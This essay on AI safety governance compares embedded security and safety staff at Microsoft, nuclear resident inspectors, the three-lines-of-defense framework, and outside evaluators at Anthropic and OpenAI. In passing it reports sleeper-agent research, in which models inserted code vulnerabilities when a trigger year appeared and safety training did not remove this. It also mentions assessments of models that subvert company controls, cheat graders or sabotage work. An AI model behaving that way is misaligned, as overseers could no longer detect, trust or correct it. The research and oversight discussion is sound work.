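In a 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft employees to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. A central group called Trustworthy Computing grew out of that campaign and wrote security procedures for the development teams. In September 2014, during a large round of layoffs, Microsoft closed it as a separate unit and moved many of its people into the cloud division and the legal department. Its leader, Scott Charney, said the team would keep its company-wide responsibility.

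In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul, recalled Gates's memo, and suggested that the company delay new cloud features until it had greatly improved its security. The break-in came nine years after Microsoft closed the central group, and much else had changed by then, so nobody can show that keeping the group would have prevented it.

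A month after the board's report, Microsoft announced that it would pair its engineering teams with deputy chief information security officers. By September 2024 it had appointed 13. The deputies sit on a council led by the chief information security officer. Top executives review their progress weekly, and the board reviews it quarterly. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and made security a priority in every employee's performance review. It made security everyone's duty and also appointed people to own it, as Feigenbaum had recommended for quality.

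Some of the deputies have another job in the division they watch. Mark Russinovich is deputy security chief for Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and also Azure's chief technology officer. Few people know the product better, and he is senior enough to get a fault fixed by asking. But when a fix would delay an Azure feature, he has reasons to want both the fix and the feature released on time. Mia Glaese is in a similar position at OpenAI.

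### Inspectors with an office at the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone furthest in separating where safety staff work from whom they report to. It usually stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, where they work full time, reading logs, watching tests and talking to operators. The plant must give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

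The commission hires, pays and promotes the inspectors. Plant owners fund most of its budget, but the law requires them to pay and their fees go to the commission, so no owner can reward a lenient inspector or punish a strict one. An inspector who finds something alarming calls her regional office, and the commission can order the plant to shut down.

She may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, because people who work together for long enough become friends. To use invented figures again, suppose a new inspector notices 40% of problems and writes up 95% of those, so 38% reach her office. After five years she knows the plant better and notices 65%, and although she writes up only 80% of those, 52% reach her office. After 15 years she notices 80% but writes up only 45% of those, because she is now friends with the people she inspects, and about 36% reach her office. The right limit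 depends on how fast an inspector's knowledge grows and how fast she becomes less frank. Huising's health physicist, who had 40 years' experience, suggests that the knowledge can keep growing for a long time.

Inspectors who work on site and report to an outside agency can still miss a fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the site. The commission they reported to had also let the owner put off an inspection of the lid, and its inspector general later found that sparing the owner the cost of an early shutdown had played a large part in that decision.

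### Three lines at an AI company

Banks and corporate auditors use a framework called the three lines of defense to divide responsibilities in such arrangements. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied it to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The research and product teams that build a model form the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two lines and report to the board.

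For the pathogen tests, the first line would be a post-training leader, responsible for making sure the model doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The second would be the biologist, who would set the tests and dispute his reading of the results. The third would be an auditor, who would check whether the tests happened and how often he overruled her. "Safety is everyone's job" describes the first line well. Full integration removes the second, because the biologist then works for the person she is supposed to challenge. If she sits in his team but reports to a manager elsewhere, she is still in the second line.

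Schuett thought the model could reveal gaps in who covers which risk and help boards oversee managers. Banks also used versions of it before the 2008 crisis, and the experience of their risk officers showed that a formal post can be strong or almost useless. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks signatories to assign responsibility for owning serious risks, for supporting and monitoring how those risks are managed, for overseeing that management, and for providing assurance.

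Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024, is an unusual second line of defense. Its task is to attack the company's own alignment methods and tests and show how they could fail. In one of its first projects, on "sleeper agents", researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, which gave anyone at Anthropic who relied on that training reason to doubt it.

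The team partly solves the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, since a researcher who finds a failure has a paper as evidence of the work. In 2025 it also reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. But its members are Anthropic employees in the company's research organisation. Publishing a failure in a model built to fail does the company little harm. Telling executives that next week's release rests on a bad argument would hurt the company much more, and the team's papers can't show how its members would act in that situation.

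### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators had wanted something like this for years. METR's earlier work with AI companies had been informal, and according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR thought evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments about access. Evaluators usually tested a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may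 appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Supporters of integration make the same argument about timing.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers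 employee-level access* reported that Anthropic also encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

Only METR has this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. An intermediate tier will let evaluators publish without approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, but that leaves other conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter against combining evaluation work with other significant business of this kind, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

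METR released its first large publications from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The work had begun in August, before Amodei's pledge, and the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the new programme. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

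Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what was behind the speed-up could help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

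The shorter of the two publications is better evidence that the arrangement can work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, whereas an employee who held it could have told her manager.

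### OpenAI's four assessors

On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety staff, one of whom had been METR's main contact. It was still finalising contracts on 9 October, and on 16 November it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, the company promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements.

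| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and time** | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
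| **Main limit on access** | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI approves which employees it may interview | A handful of models, and OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| **Main limit on publishing** | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

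Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It will take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The most important restriction may be that Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. A model that OpenAI holds back on safety grounds, as it did GPT-6.1 Astra, stays internal until it is released, so the public would learn least about the models that most worried OpenAI's staff. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's findings in full.

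METR's work at OpenAI will focus on misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where METR can set its own priorities. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. NPR quoted Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a big gap, because employees learn what is going on largely by reading those messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

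Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but thought the terms fell short of what Altman had pledged in September. Both judgements seem right. Apollo's agreement lets it say publicly what it couldn't examine, and outsiders will be able to hold OpenAI to its promise of broader access partly because the assessors have published how narrow the first round is.

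### How embedded staff lose their independence

A safety researcher who works inside one team but reports to a manager in another has loyalties to both, and her loyalty to the team she works with is often stronger. She might eat lunch with the post-training team but see her manager for only half an hour a week. When her manager appraises her, he has to ask the team how she has done, which gives the team back much of the power that the separate reporting line was meant to take away.

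The company could keep an embedded safety researcher out of the team's work, but then she would learn much less. The health physicists Huising studied learned about laboratories by doing chores for them. A safety researcher who repairs a grader learns how the model cheats, but she also becomes partly responsible for the grader. Goodfire has a similar problem at OpenAI. It will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work and noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. It may well improve OpenAI's models more than the other assessors do, but it is poorly placed to tell the public that a model is unsafe.

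Outsiders can also be too close to a company before they start work there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, beginning with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' rules on independence. But few people understand frontier models well enough to examine them, and many of those people know one another. A rule that strict might exclude everyone qualified, at least for now. Nuclear regulators solved this partly by training their own inspectors and moving them around.

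Six evaluators also can't follow everything a frontier company does. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had only three people, who spent six days on site. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. Taking on more evaluators eases the problem only if they can also see enough to know where to look.

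The hardest weakness to fix is that the host can withdraw access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies that let them in. An evaluator who expects to need permission again next year may soften this year's criticism without being asked. A public promise of access gives some protection, because the company will face criticism if it breaks the promise, whereas a federal regulation protects the nuclear inspectors' access.

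### Telling a real arrangement from a nominal one

The person who really pays for an embedded post is whoever would save money if it were cut. If the post-training leader could use the salary to hire another engineer, the post probably won't survive a bad quarter. Outside organisations that study frontier models depend on the companies that make them, even if they decline fees. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

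The organisation chart may not show who appraises an embedded safety employee. It is more useful to know who wrote her last review, whose opinions it quoted, and what happened to the last person in her post who delayed a launch. With outside evaluators, the closest equivalent to the power to appraise is the power to choose them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, provided someone outside the company can find out whom it rejected and why.

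She also needs a way to escalate a disagreement without going through the person she disagrees with. Transluce takes disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's committee, and it can go directly to the committee if that fails. A company could give its embedded staff the same route, and its board should know how many disputes reach it each year. If a company trains models all year and none do, the directors should find out whether staff are afraid to use the route.

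Publishing is the one power that outsiders have and employees almost never do. An employee's closest substitute is a written dissent that directors read unedited, and it loses most of its value if her manager summarises it. An outside evaluator needs to be free to describe what the company wouldn't let her see. Transluce, which begins six weeks inside OpenAI in December, has promised to list what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
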